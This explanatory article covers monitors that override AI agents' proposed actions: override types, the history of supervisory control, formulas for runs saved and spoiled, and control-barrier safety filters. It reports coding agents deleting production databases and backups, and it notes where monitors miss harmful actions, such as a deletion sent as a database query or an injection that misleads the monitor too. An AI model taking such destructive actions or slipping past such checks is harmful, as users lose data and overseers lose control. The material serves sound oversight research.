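# How far a monitor should override an AI agent's actions

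## What does it mean for a monitor to override an agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, calling other programs or moving a robot's arm. Most current agents are built around a large language model. A monitor is a person or program that sees each action the agent proposes before it is executed. The monitor can allow the action, block it, replace it with another, or temporarily take control. It overrides the agent when its decision makes what is executed differ from what the agent proposed.

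Monitors are a normal part of agent software. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) studied 21 production systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions while the agent is working. There is less agreement about how much a monitor should do. An agent that nobody checks can destroy a company's records in seconds, but one that has to wait for approval at every step saves little time. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that intervening on individual actions defeats the autonomy that people deploy agents for.

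### A command that deletes too much

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to clear the test data out of a company's database. The test records are in a table called `orders_test`, and customers' real orders are in the production table, `orders`. The agent proposes a command that deletes every table whose name begins with "orders". The command would delete the test data, but it would also delete the customers' real orders.

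Such incidents have happened. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage. A year earlier, an agent made by Replit reportedly wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change production systems. Fortune (2025) put the loss at data on more than 1,200 executives. In the case closest to the example, which Antipov (2026) reported in July in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

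### The loop of proposal and execution

Call the situation before the command runs the state, s. It includes the database, the files and the user's request. The agent's policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and in s it yields a proposed action, a. The monitor receives s, a and the history h of everything that has happened so far, and it returns an executed action, a′:

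a′ = M(s, a, h)

The database responds to a′, even if the agent proposed a different action. Its response produces the next state, in which the agent makes its next proposal. The monitor let the action pass if a′ equals a, and overrode the agent otherwise.

*Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) describes about the smallest working version of an override for language-model agents. A layer of ordinary code between the model and its environment receives the proposed action, the trajectory and the state. It then either runs the action or blocks it and returns a message the model can read.

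The usual mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. Its basic model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a numerical reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In this model, the system always takes the action its policy picks.

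Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. They add one term, P_A(a′ | π, s), the probability that action a′ runs in state s when the agent has policy π. Without a monitor this is just π(a′ | s). Their simplest example of a monitor is one with a list of permitted actions:

P_A(a′ | π, s) = π(a′ | s) / Z if a′ is on the list, and 0 if it is not

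Here Z is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. Suppose the coding agent would propose the broad deletion with probability 0.6, propose deleting only `orders_test` with probability 0.3, and ask the user with probability 0.1. If the monitor blocks the broad deletion, Z is 0.4, so the agent deletes only `orders_test` with probability 0.75 and asks the user with probability 0.25. The monitor has removed one option and kept the agent's relative preferences among the rest, without suggesting its own way to clear the test data.

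Because P_A depends on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tries to read the internal activity of the agent's network and blocks any action that this activity suggests is wrong. The model doesn't represent history separately, but the state can include it.

### The possible responses, from weakest to strongest

The monitor can allow the command, and the production table is then deleted. Allowing is the right response to the great majority of actions, but the monitor still has to observe them. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes observing a step from interfering with it, and argues that a monitor observing only the steps where it expects to interfere will lack the record it needs for later decisions. For example, a monitor that had seen the agent connect to the production server ten steps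 earlier would interpret the deletion command differently.

A monitor can warn an agent by adding text to what it reads, without blocking anything. The system in *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) appends 50 to 100 tokens of advice when an agent has, for instance, performed 14 exploratory operations in a row without progress. The model may follow or ignore this advice. Strictly speaking, a warning isn't an override, because the agent still chooses what to run next. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a harness that steps in after a tool has run but before the agent sees the result, and also after the agent has written a piece of text. That is early enough to correct a bad plan, but too late to prevent a deletion that the tool call has already carried out.

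A monitor that is a program can also hold the command and ask a person, who may approve it, refuse it or send back something narrower. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) train a small model to sort every proposed action into execute, ask or refuse, with one adjustable threshold for how cautious it should be. But people tire of being asked. Wang and colleagues note that one request to refactor a login module can set off dozens of approval prompts, and they compare these to browser security warnings, which users click through more than 90% of the time. A user who has approved thirty harmless file edits may well approve the deletion of `orders` too.

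A veto blocks the action and puts nothing in its place. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a script that inspects shell commands before they run and denies any that contain `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. A veto stops only the actions its test detects, so this script would miss the deletion in the example if the agent sent it as a database query. A veto that did catch the deletion would save both tables, but the user would still have a database full of test data.

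The monitor can also replace a wrong command with the right one, in this case a command that deletes `orders_test` and leaves `orders` alone. This is harder than a veto because the monitor has to work out the right command as well as detect that the proposed one is wrong. Engineers use the term "safety filter" for a program that routinely passes safe actions unchanged and alters unsafe ones.

Tallam describes two ways to get the narrower result. The monitor can rewrite the command, and the agent then gets the new version back as if it were the original and continues reasoning from it. Or the monitor can leave the command unchanged and cut the agent's permissions for that step, so the part that touches production fails. Reduced permissions would have helped in the real cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the Replit deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production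 during a development task, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* mentions access tokens at PocketOS that were broad enough for the agent to reach from one environment into another.

Undoing differs from the other items on the list because the proposed action runs without being overridden, and the monitor reverses its effects afterwards. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's workspace and its context (the text the model is working from) to an earlier checkpoint, so that the agent doesn't keep reasoning from events that have been reversed. Effects outside the workspace are harder to undo. Tallam points out that a rollback needs an inverse for every operation since the checkpoint, and nobody can unsend an email. He proposes classifying actions beforehand by whether anything can compensate for them, and requiring explicit authorisation for those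 where nothing can. PocketOS is an example of what can happen without that preparation. According to TechSpot, one call erased the storage volume that held both the live data and the backups, with no confirmation step.

In a takeover, the monitor or a simpler trusted program called a fallback controller acts in place of the agent for some time. Here it might finish the whole clean-up, table by table, before it returns the session to the agent.

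Shutting down an agent ends its run, whereas a temporary interruption eventually returns control to it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives an example of why this difference matters. Some truck drivers switch off their automatic brake assistant near highway entrances, where merging cars trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that turns the assistant off for only a limited time.

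Some of these responses make sense only before an action and others only once it is under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that can allow, modify, deny or escalate before execution, and continue, pause, stop, roll back or hand over during it. In simulated trials, rival systems that checked actions only beforehand did that part equally well. As expected, they detected none of the violations that arose during execution, because they stopped checking once the action started, while the full system detected 61%. A check beforehand can't catch a robot arm that drifts off course halfway through a permitted movement. A database deletion leaves little time to intervene once it starts, so preventing a harmful one depends almost entirely on the check beforehand.

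### Three things "how far" can mean

The order from allowing an action to shutting the agent down is only a rough ranking by strength. Replacing an action requires more judgement from the monitor than vetoing it, but can leave more of what the agent intended in place. Asking a person is a more severe intervention the longer the agent has to wait for an answer. The ranking is rough because "strength" combines three different quantities.

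One dimension of override is frequency, or how often the monitor steps in. A monitor can raise false alarms, intervening in runs that would have gone well without it, or miss failures, not intervening in runs that go badly. *Your Agent Has a Genome* describes a system that originally had a rule to terminate long sequences of actions, based on the reasonable guess that an agent still working after many steps was lost. Deployment data then showed that tasks running past 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time. Terminating those tasks would nearly always have been a false alarm, so the developers disabled the rule. *AgentTether* limits frequency directly with a cooldown between interventions.

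Another is the size of the change, the distance between a and a′. For a steering angle this is simple subtraction, but it is much less clear what to measure for a command. The narrowed deletion differs from the original by a few characters, and those characters determine whether the company keeps its orders. Counting the tables affected seems better than counting characters, but the monitor must then be able to predict what a command will do.

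Overrides also differ in how long they last. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a robot that decides at every moment whether to take over from one that takes over and carries out a whole sub-task. Both replace the person's input completely while they are in charge, but they differ in how many steps pass before the person is back in control.

These quantities can vary separately. A monitor that narrows every deletion command as far as possible intervenes often, but it changes little and returns control immediately. Another monitor might do nothing for weeks, then detect a threat to `orders` and run the rest of the session itself. It intervenes rarely, but it changes a lot and keeps control for a long time. Someone who says monitors should "intervene less" might be objecting to either one.

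### Where the question comes from

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, though they divided the roles differently. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) trace one strand of this work to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on operating a distant robot. In what Ferrell and Sheridan called supervisory control, a person sets intermediate goals and the robot achieves some of them by itself. Baum and colleagues list the five jobs that Sheridan gave the supervisor: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar.

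*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote operation of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and became famous for its ten levels of automation. The levels range from the person doing everything to the computer acting and ignoring the person. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If a coding agent proposes a deletion and nobody responds, it keeps waiting at level five but goes ahead with the deletion at level six once the time runs out.

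A single scale turned out to be too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A monitor might do all of the analysis, including detecting that the pattern matches a production table, but leave the choice of action to a person.

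The 1978 report also distinguished shared control from traded control. In shared control, both parties act on the same task at once, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both apply force to one steering wheel. In traded control, they take turns, as when a car drives itself for an hour and then returns control to the driver. Abbink and colleagues' stricter definition of shared control excludes simple warning systems, which help a person perceive but never act. It also requires a task that either party could, in ideal conditions, do alone. Some shared-control systems blend the two inputs by executing a weighted combination of them. Most overrides of a coding agent are closer to trading, because the command that runs comes from either the agent or the monitor, even if the monitor's turn lasts for only one command.

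Ideas from this work need care when applied to monitors, because the roles are reversed. In most of it, the machine assists a person, and the person's aims are authoritative. Hagenow's survey describes a human who gives input to an intelligent robot, with the actions of both combined towards shared goals. Abbink and colleagues say that in a conflict the robot should leave the human the time and ability to influence what it does. Oh and colleagues designed their method to keep authority with the user, partly because earlier studies found that people fight assistance that goes against their intentions, and that some prefer to stay in control even when the task takes longer.

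A monitor for an AI agent reviews actions that a machine proposes. The coding agent has no standing of its own, so nobody is obliged to respect its choice to delete `orders`. The authority lies with the user, who asked for something narrower and may not be watching. One reason to intervene less with a driver or wheelchair user is that the car or wheelchair is their own, and that reason mostly doesn't apply here.

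Another reason for restraint is that the agent may understand the task better than the monitor does. A monitor that vetoed every deletion would frustrate the user as well as obstruct the agent. The monitor can also be wrong or compromised. Wang and colleagues warn that when one language model monitors another, hidden instructions that mislead the agent may also mislead the monitor. The case for restraint then has to rest on how the user's task turns out when the monitor steps in, compared with how it would have turned out if the agent had continued.

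## When does stepping in do more good than harm?

Comparing the good and harm of stepping in requires running the same tasks twice, once with the agent alone and once with the monitor. Many tasks end the same way both times. Of the rest, some fail when the agent works alone and succeed with the monitor (recoveries), and others do the reverse (disruptions). Whether recoveries outnumber disruptions depends partly on the monitor and partly on how often the agent fails alone.

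### Runs saved and runs spoiled

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, put this into a formula. Let p be the failure rate of the agent alone. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of failing runs that the monitor saves, and d the disruption rate, the share of succeeding runs that it spoils. A share p of all tasks fails without the monitor, which saves r of them. The remaining share, 1 − p, succeeds without the monitor, which spoils d of them. So

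change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The monitor helps when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p gives p·(r + d) > d, or

p > d / (r + d)

If r and d are equal, the monitor helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

The paper's worked case comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. In a pilot of 50 tasks, an agent built on the small model Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The monitor's recovery rate was about 12% and its disruption rate about 56%, which puts the threshold at 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. The agent's failure rate is above this threshold, so the monitor should help. Out of 100 such tasks, the monitor would save about 10.7 of the 89 that fail without it and spoil about 6.2 of the 11 that succeed. The net gain is 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.7 that the pilot measured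 for the better of two kinds of intervention. The monitor helped overall, even though it spoiled more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the agent rarely succeeded without it.

An agent with an 11% success rate succeeds on only five or six tasks per pass of a 50-task pilot, so the 56% disruption rate is a rough estimate. That hardly matters here, because with p at 89% and r at 12%, the disruption rate could rise to 97% before the monitor did net harm. The result is more sensitive to the recovery rate, which would only have to fall from 12% to below 7% for the monitor to do net harm.

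Some of the 56% may also be luck. Language-model agents are random enough that a second run of the same task can end differently even without a monitor. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving every task, half of its failures in a first unmonitored run would become successes in a second, and half of its successes would become failures, so r and d would both be 50%. The formula would still correctly give a net change of zero because the luck cancels, but r and d taken separately overstate the monitor's effect.

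The formula also implies that monitors of this kind become harder to justify as agents improve. If an agent fails 5% of the time, a monitor that prevents half of those failures does more good than harm only if it turns at most 2.6% of the successes into failures.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The monitor in these experiments was a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads a run in progress and estimates the probability that it will fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, labelling each step by how its run ended. On tasks it had not seen, it reached an AUROC of 0.94, so given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rates the failing run as riskier 94% of the time. A critic with 14 billion parameters did no better.

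When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that the run was likely to fail. The researchers tested each response with the critic's raw probabilities and with corrected ones, for a total of four variants. They tested three agents on ALFWorld, HotPotQA (questions whose answers draw on several documents) and GAIA (general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools). The table gives each agent's success rate alone and with the variant that worked best for it.

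| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Best variant with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

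Even the critic's best variant lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score on GAIA by 30 points. The largest gain in any setting was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld with warnings. That gain is statistically significant but near the limit of what 202 tasks can detect, while MiniMax-M2.1's losses are far too large to be noise.

Most of the damage on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, on runs where the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent immediately gave the correct name, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic raised an alarm. The agent then switched to searching, which set off another alarm, and it ran out of steps without giving an answer. This happened often with MiniMax-M2.1, where the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Interventions also corrected some wrong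 answers. Asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, the agent first guessed Carter, but the alarms led it to look this up and find that it was Seals.

The critic's accuracy made surprisingly little difference. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the success rate was 51% when steps were undone on the critic's alarms and 49% when they were undone at random moments, about as often as the critic would have. A rule that forbade intervention before step five gave 53%, and leaving the agent alone gave 57%. On ALFWorld, however, the late-only rule did worse than acting early, and late undoing left the agent slightly worse off than having no monitor, so waiting a few steps is not always better.

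Even a perfect critic would have produced limited gains. If the monitor intervenes only on runs that would fail, d is zero and the change in success rate is just p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this maximum gain on HotPotQA at 7.7 percentage points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Qwen-3-8B fails 43% of the time, so a gain of 7.7 points means that undoing a step and trying again rescues about 18% of its failing runs. The other 82% still fail after a retry, even if the monitor correctly predicts the failure.

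They recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on a monitor, to measure the agent's failure rate (p) and the monitor's recovery and disruption rates (r and d). The pilot has to use the same kind of task as the deployment. Their pooled counts from HotPotQA and GAIA give Qwen-3-8B a recovery rate of 17% and a disruption rate of 22%, which means a monitor should help if the agent fails more than 56% of the time. On GAIA alone the agent fails 81% of the time, well above that threshold, yet all four monitor variants made it worse.

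### The same alarm with a better response

Vasudev and colleagues attribute r and d mainly to the agent, but the responses they tested were deliberately simple. Later work on coding agents suggests that the response matters a good deal too. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also used a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor to predict failure, this time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. When the monitor raised an alarm, the system stopped the run and started the same agent again.

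One paper compared two kinds of restart after the same alarms. At a setting that tolerated false alarms on about a quarter of good runs, the monitor stopped roughly 39 of every 100 runs, of which about 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch saved 20.2% of the stopped runs that would have failed and lost 27.5% of those that would have succeeded. That is 4.6 runs saved and 4.4 lost per 100, so the success rate rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. In the second kind of restart, the new run could inspect the interrupted run's code changes and apply or ignore them. This saved 28.9% and lost 8.8%, or 6.6 runs saved and 1.4 lost per 100, and raised the success rate to 71.8%.

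Keeping the earlier edits improved both sides of the formula. It helped failing runs and made false alarms much less destructive, because an agent that had been on the right track could continue from its own work. However, it increased token use by 44%, compared with 18% for the cold restart.

Advice given during the run, without a restart, helped the weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, but hurt the stronger one, Qwen3.6-27B. Comments from a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, raised the first agent's success rate by 4.2 points and lowered the second's by 3.2 points. Wang, Lyu and colleagues think such comments interrupt reasoning that a stronger agent would have completed correctly.

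The single-digit ceiling that Vasudev and colleagues found applies to undoing a step, and other responses can exceed it. Canale and Soulis (2026) report in *ReplayRCA* that supervisors able to replace one action before an irreversible step gained 18 to 29 points after a penalty was subtracted for each interruption. Failures were deliberately made common in these runs.

### Why a failure score cannot settle the matter

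A monitor that uses only the probability of failure has to treat two equally risky sessions alike, even if a takeover would help in only one. Suppose two sessions of the coding agent from the earlier example each have an 82% chance of failing. In the first, the agent keeps querying the wrong server, and a takeover is worthwhile because a stronger model could finish the clean-up. In the second, the agent has already deleted `orders` and there is no backup, so a takeover is useless and the best course is to stop and tell the user.

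Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, make this precise. Write Q_a(h) for the expected result of choosing response a after history h, with all costs included. The intervention value is

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h)

If the monitor can only intervene or let the agent continue, it should intervene whenever τ(h), the expected gain from intervening rather than continuing, is positive. A failure score estimates how continuing will turn out (Q_continue), but not how intervening will (Q_intervene).

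Recalibrating a poor risk score so that runs with a score of 0.8 fail 80% of the time, a common response, doesn't help here. Recalibration applies an increasing function T to the score g, and T(g(h)) > T(t) holds exactly when g(h) > t. Any set of states that the new score can pick out with a threshold could therefore already be picked out with the old one. If the two sessions had the same score before, they have the same score afterwards. In the ALFWorld data of Zhang and colleagues, a standard correction cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 without changing the quality of the resulting decisions. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed together all along the scale.

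Estimating Q_intervene is harder than estimating the risk of failure, because an ordinary log records only what happened after the chosen response. The researchers got around this by replaying each run to a given point and trying every option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert planner, or quitting. They scored success as +1, failure as −1 and quitting as 0, with small deductions for intervening and for each step. They defined regret as the difference in score between the best option and the chosen one.

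They then trained the same kind of predictor on the same 26 features of a run, changing only what it learned to predict. Average regret was 0.513 when it was trained to predict failure and 0.094 when it was trained to predict the result of intervening, so most of the regret with the first came from the choice of what to predict.

Oddly, training directly on the difference τ(h) gave a somewhat higher regret, 0.152, probably because the monitor could also quit. If continuing is worth −1.05 and intervening −0.30, the difference strongly favours intervening, but quitting is worth 0 and is better than both. Predicting the two values separately avoids this problem and gave the lowest regret, 0.069. It was also the most robust choice when the expert planner took over for only two or three steps. In those trials, predicting only the result of intervening did worse on average than predicting failure.

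The planner in these comparisons was close to ideal, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks in which GPT-5.4 took over from a much smaller model. A monitor that reacted to the risk of failure called for a takeover in 48% of tasks, and the overall success rate was 37%. A monitor trained on the results of intervening called for a takeover in 35% of tasks, and the success rate was 45%. The rate was 40% when every task was handed over and 24% when none were. GPT-5.4 always kept control until the task ended, so the test doesn't show when it should hand control back.

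This is good evidence that a monitor can intervene less and achieve more, but the offline comparison isolates the cause better. The two live monitors differed in more than their training target, and both could quit, so part of the advantage may come from quitting at better moments. The better monitor scored only 0.03 higher than it would have by giving up on every task at the first opportunity.

The benefit also mostly disappears when the available intervention is weak. On school mathematics problems and HotPotQA questions, where intervening meant asking the same model to check its answer, the better-trained monitor reduced regret by only 0.029 and 0.019, and the second is indistinguishable from zero. Trying every option from the same point also requires an environment that can return to that point, which rules out irreversible actions.

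### False alarms on a robot arm

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, applied the branching method to robots. They simulated arms that pick up and place objects, controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Every eight or ten steps they saved the complete state of the simulator and the controlling model. Later they restored each state many times, with small random disturbances, and either let the robot carry on or ran a short scripted manoeuvre. In the manoeuvre, the arm freezes, lowers and releases whatever it is holding if the gripper is closed, pulls back and resumes the task. They ran 128,340 continuations in total.

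These data show the last point at which recovery was still possible, defined as the latest saved state from which some available response succeeds at least half the time. Of 66 failed runs by one model, OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 had any such state if the robot carried on. With the scripted manoeuvre available as well, 34 did, and the typical last point moved from step 44 to step 64 of a 220-step run. Whether a situation is recoverable therefore depends on what the monitor can do. The manoeuvre wasn't always an improvement. On a deliberately weakened version of the model, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable by carrying on, but only 43 were recoverable with the manoeuvre.

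One of the monitors tested raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for some time. On failing runs, it did so at step 133 on average, long after the typical last chance to step in. But that chance often passes so early that alarms raised at random moments are usually late too.

An alarm that comes too late to rescue a run can still save time, because the robot can stop, reset and start afresh instead of struggling on until it times out. Whether this pays depends on how often the monitor stops a run that would have succeeded. Let k be the share of failing runs that the monitor catches, s the cost saved by stopping one early, f the share of good runs that it stops by mistake, and w the cost of each such mistake. Stopping pays when p·k·s is larger than (1 − p)·f·w, which gives a break-even false-alarm rate of

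f* = [p / (1 − p)] · k·s / w

This has the same structure as the recovery and disruption formula, but uses losses instead of numbers of runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure losses in resets and count a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset. OpenVLA-OFT failed 13.7% of the time, and the monitor caught 87.9% of the failures. Stopping a failing run at step 133 instead of step 220 saved about 0.09 resets. Stopping a good run lost about 1.24 resets, which includes the reset itself and a new attempt that might fail. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from almost 14 caught failures, and the break-even false-alarm rate was 1.01%.

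The researchers tuned the monitor for a 5% false-alarm rate, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Using it required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening. Even a monitor that recognised every failing run at the first step would have needed a false-alarm rate below about 3% to improve on never intervening, so the 5% target was itself far too high.

When the same alarms triggered the scripted manoeuvre instead of a full reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, depending on the monitor. A robot that pauses, backs off and resumes loses much less to a false alarm than one that starts again. But for the two unweakened models, no monitor was shown to reduce the cost compared with having none, even with the manoeuvre. When each alarm threshold was instead chosen to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response had thresholds so high that they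 never raised an alarm.

These figures depend on the robot failing rarely and harmlessly. One monitor did reduce costs on a weakened model that failed 34% of the time. All 262 failures in the experiments were timeouts, in which the arm ran out of steps but broke nothing and hurt nobody. Preventing a failure gains little if the failure wastes only a little time.

### When one failure costs far more than another

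The success-rate formula counts every failed run equally. That is reasonable for trivia questions, where a wrong answer does about the same damage whether the agent or the monitor caused it, but not for the agent that is about to delete `orders`. If the monitor wrongly blocks a harmless deletion, the user loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly allows a harmful one, the company loses its customers' orders.

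Suppose that the monitor can only allow or block, that a block fully prevents a loss L, and that a wrongful block costs c. Let q be the probability that the proposed action is harmful. Allowing it costs q·L on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)·c. Blocking is cheaper when

q > c / (c + L)

With c = 5 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%. If one of 200 proposed deletions would destroy the orders, blocking all 200 costs 199 × 5 = 995 and saves 1,000. The company gains 5 overall, even though the monitor is wrong 199 times out of 200.

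This reasoning is standard in other fields. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for automatic classifiers, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. In medicine, under Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds the point where treating and not treating have equal expected utility (*The threshold model revisited*). That threshold can be very low or very high. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

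Adding costs to the recovery and disruption formula shows how much difference they make. If each failure costs L and each spoiled run costs c, the monitor reduces the total cost when p·r·L is larger than (1 − p)·d·c, or

p > d·c / (r·L + d·c)

The ALFWorld monitor saved 12% of failing runs and spoiled 56% of good ones. If a failure and a spoiled run are equally bad, the monitor helps only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. If a failure is 200 times as bad (L = 1,000 and c = 5), that threshold drops to 2.3%. A monitor that lowers an agent's success rate could therefore be well worth running where failures are catastrophic, although nobody has measured whether it would save the same share of those failures.

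The two results therefore support different amounts of intervention for different actions by the same agent. If the coding agent seems to be reading files in a roundabout way, the worst outcome is a failed task, and the experiments suggest leaving the agent alone unless it fails most of the time and the monitor has something better to offer. If the agent proposes to delete a table, the monitor can reasonably block it on a faint suspicion. A monitor with one threshold for every action would interrupt file reading far too often or allow too many deletions.

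Here, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' example, a risk score is enough to decide because of the assumption that a block always prevents the loss. If the intervention works equally well everywhere, only the probability of harm varies between states. The assumption is plausible for a veto that arrives before the command runs, but an agent still trying to delete the tables may find another command that does so. If a block prevents the loss only one time in ten, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5% to 4.8%.

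Calibration matters when a threshold is calculated from costs, but recalibrating a score is pointless if someone will choose the threshold afterwards by trial and error. A calculated threshold of 0.5% is useful only if actions with that score are harmful about once in 200 times. This is difficult to check because a thousand such actions would include only about five harmful ones.

The calculation for a single action treats the harm from a wrongful block, c, as constant, but c also rises when a monitor blocks very often. A false-block rate of 1% per action gives about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block in a run of 50 actions, and the *Roseanne* run shows how one unnecessary intervention can lead to several more. If blocking means asking the user, frequent questions also make the user pay less attention, which makes the answers less useful.

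A large enough L would justify blocking almost anything. At L = 1,000,000 the threshold is 0.0005%, and few commands that write to a production database are safer than that. The way to avoid this is to reduce L. A tested backup, stored where the agent can't reach it, might reduce the loss from a deleted table from 1,000 to 50, which raises the threshold from 0.5% to 9% and lets the agent work with far fewer interruptions. Reducing c lowers the threshold, so a monitor that makes smaller changes can step in more often. If it could narrow the deletion to `orders_test` instead of blocking it, the loss from a mistaken override might fall from 5 to 0.5, and overriding would be worthwhile at a risk of only 0.05%.

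## How can a monitor change an action as little as possible?

Control engineers use safety filters to keep corrections small. They define which actions are safe in the current state, and the filter executes whichever of these is closest to the proposed action:

a′ = the action â in A_safe(s) that minimises ‖a − â‖

Here A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, and ‖a − â‖ is the distance between the proposed action a and a candidate â. If a is safe, it is the closest safe action, so the monitor leaves it unchanged.

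The distance is easy to calculate for speeds and steering angles. Working out A_safe(s) is harder, because an action can be harmless now and still lead to a state where every later action ends in an accident. A car that is still on the road but going too fast to make the next bend is already in such a state.

### A speed limit that falls with distance

One common way to define A_safe(s) is a control barrier function. This gives each state a number B(s), which is zero or more where the system is safe and negative where it isn't. In its simplest form, the filter accepts an action only if

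rate of change of B(s) ≥ −α · B(s)

The constant α sets how quickly the system may approach the limit. B may fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as B approaches zero, so B never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. Let B be its distance d from the wall in metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. The distance falls at the robot's speed v, so the condition is −v ≥ −0.5·d, or v ≤ 0.5·d. At 2 m from the wall, the limit is 1.0 m/s, so the filter reduces a proposed 1.6 m/s to 1.0 m/s but leaves a proposed 0.8 m/s unchanged. At 1 m, the limit is 0.5 m/s, so the filter reduces 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s. If the robot starts 2 m from the wall and the agent always proposes more than the limit, the robot is 1.21 m away after one second and 0.27 m away after four, and it never reaches the wall.

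That calculation assumes continuous checking, but a real filter checks at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot covers at most 5% of the remaining distance to the wall before the next check. If it checks every 3 seconds, a robot 2 m away and moving at the permitted 1.0 m/s hits the wall before the next check.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable B is hard to find when obstacles move. They also describe a filter that looks ahead instead. It searches for a short sequence of actions that starts close to the proposed action and ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. If it can't find such a sequence, it carries out the rest of the last one it found.

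### Stepping in rarely and changing little

"As little as possible" can also mean as rarely as possible. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a least-restrictive filter in this sense. They start from the largest set of states in which some way of acting can avoid failure forever. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system inside that set. A least-restrictive filter then meets two conditions:

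1. Whatever the agent proposes, the executed action is safe.
2. Every safe action that the agent proposes passes unchanged.

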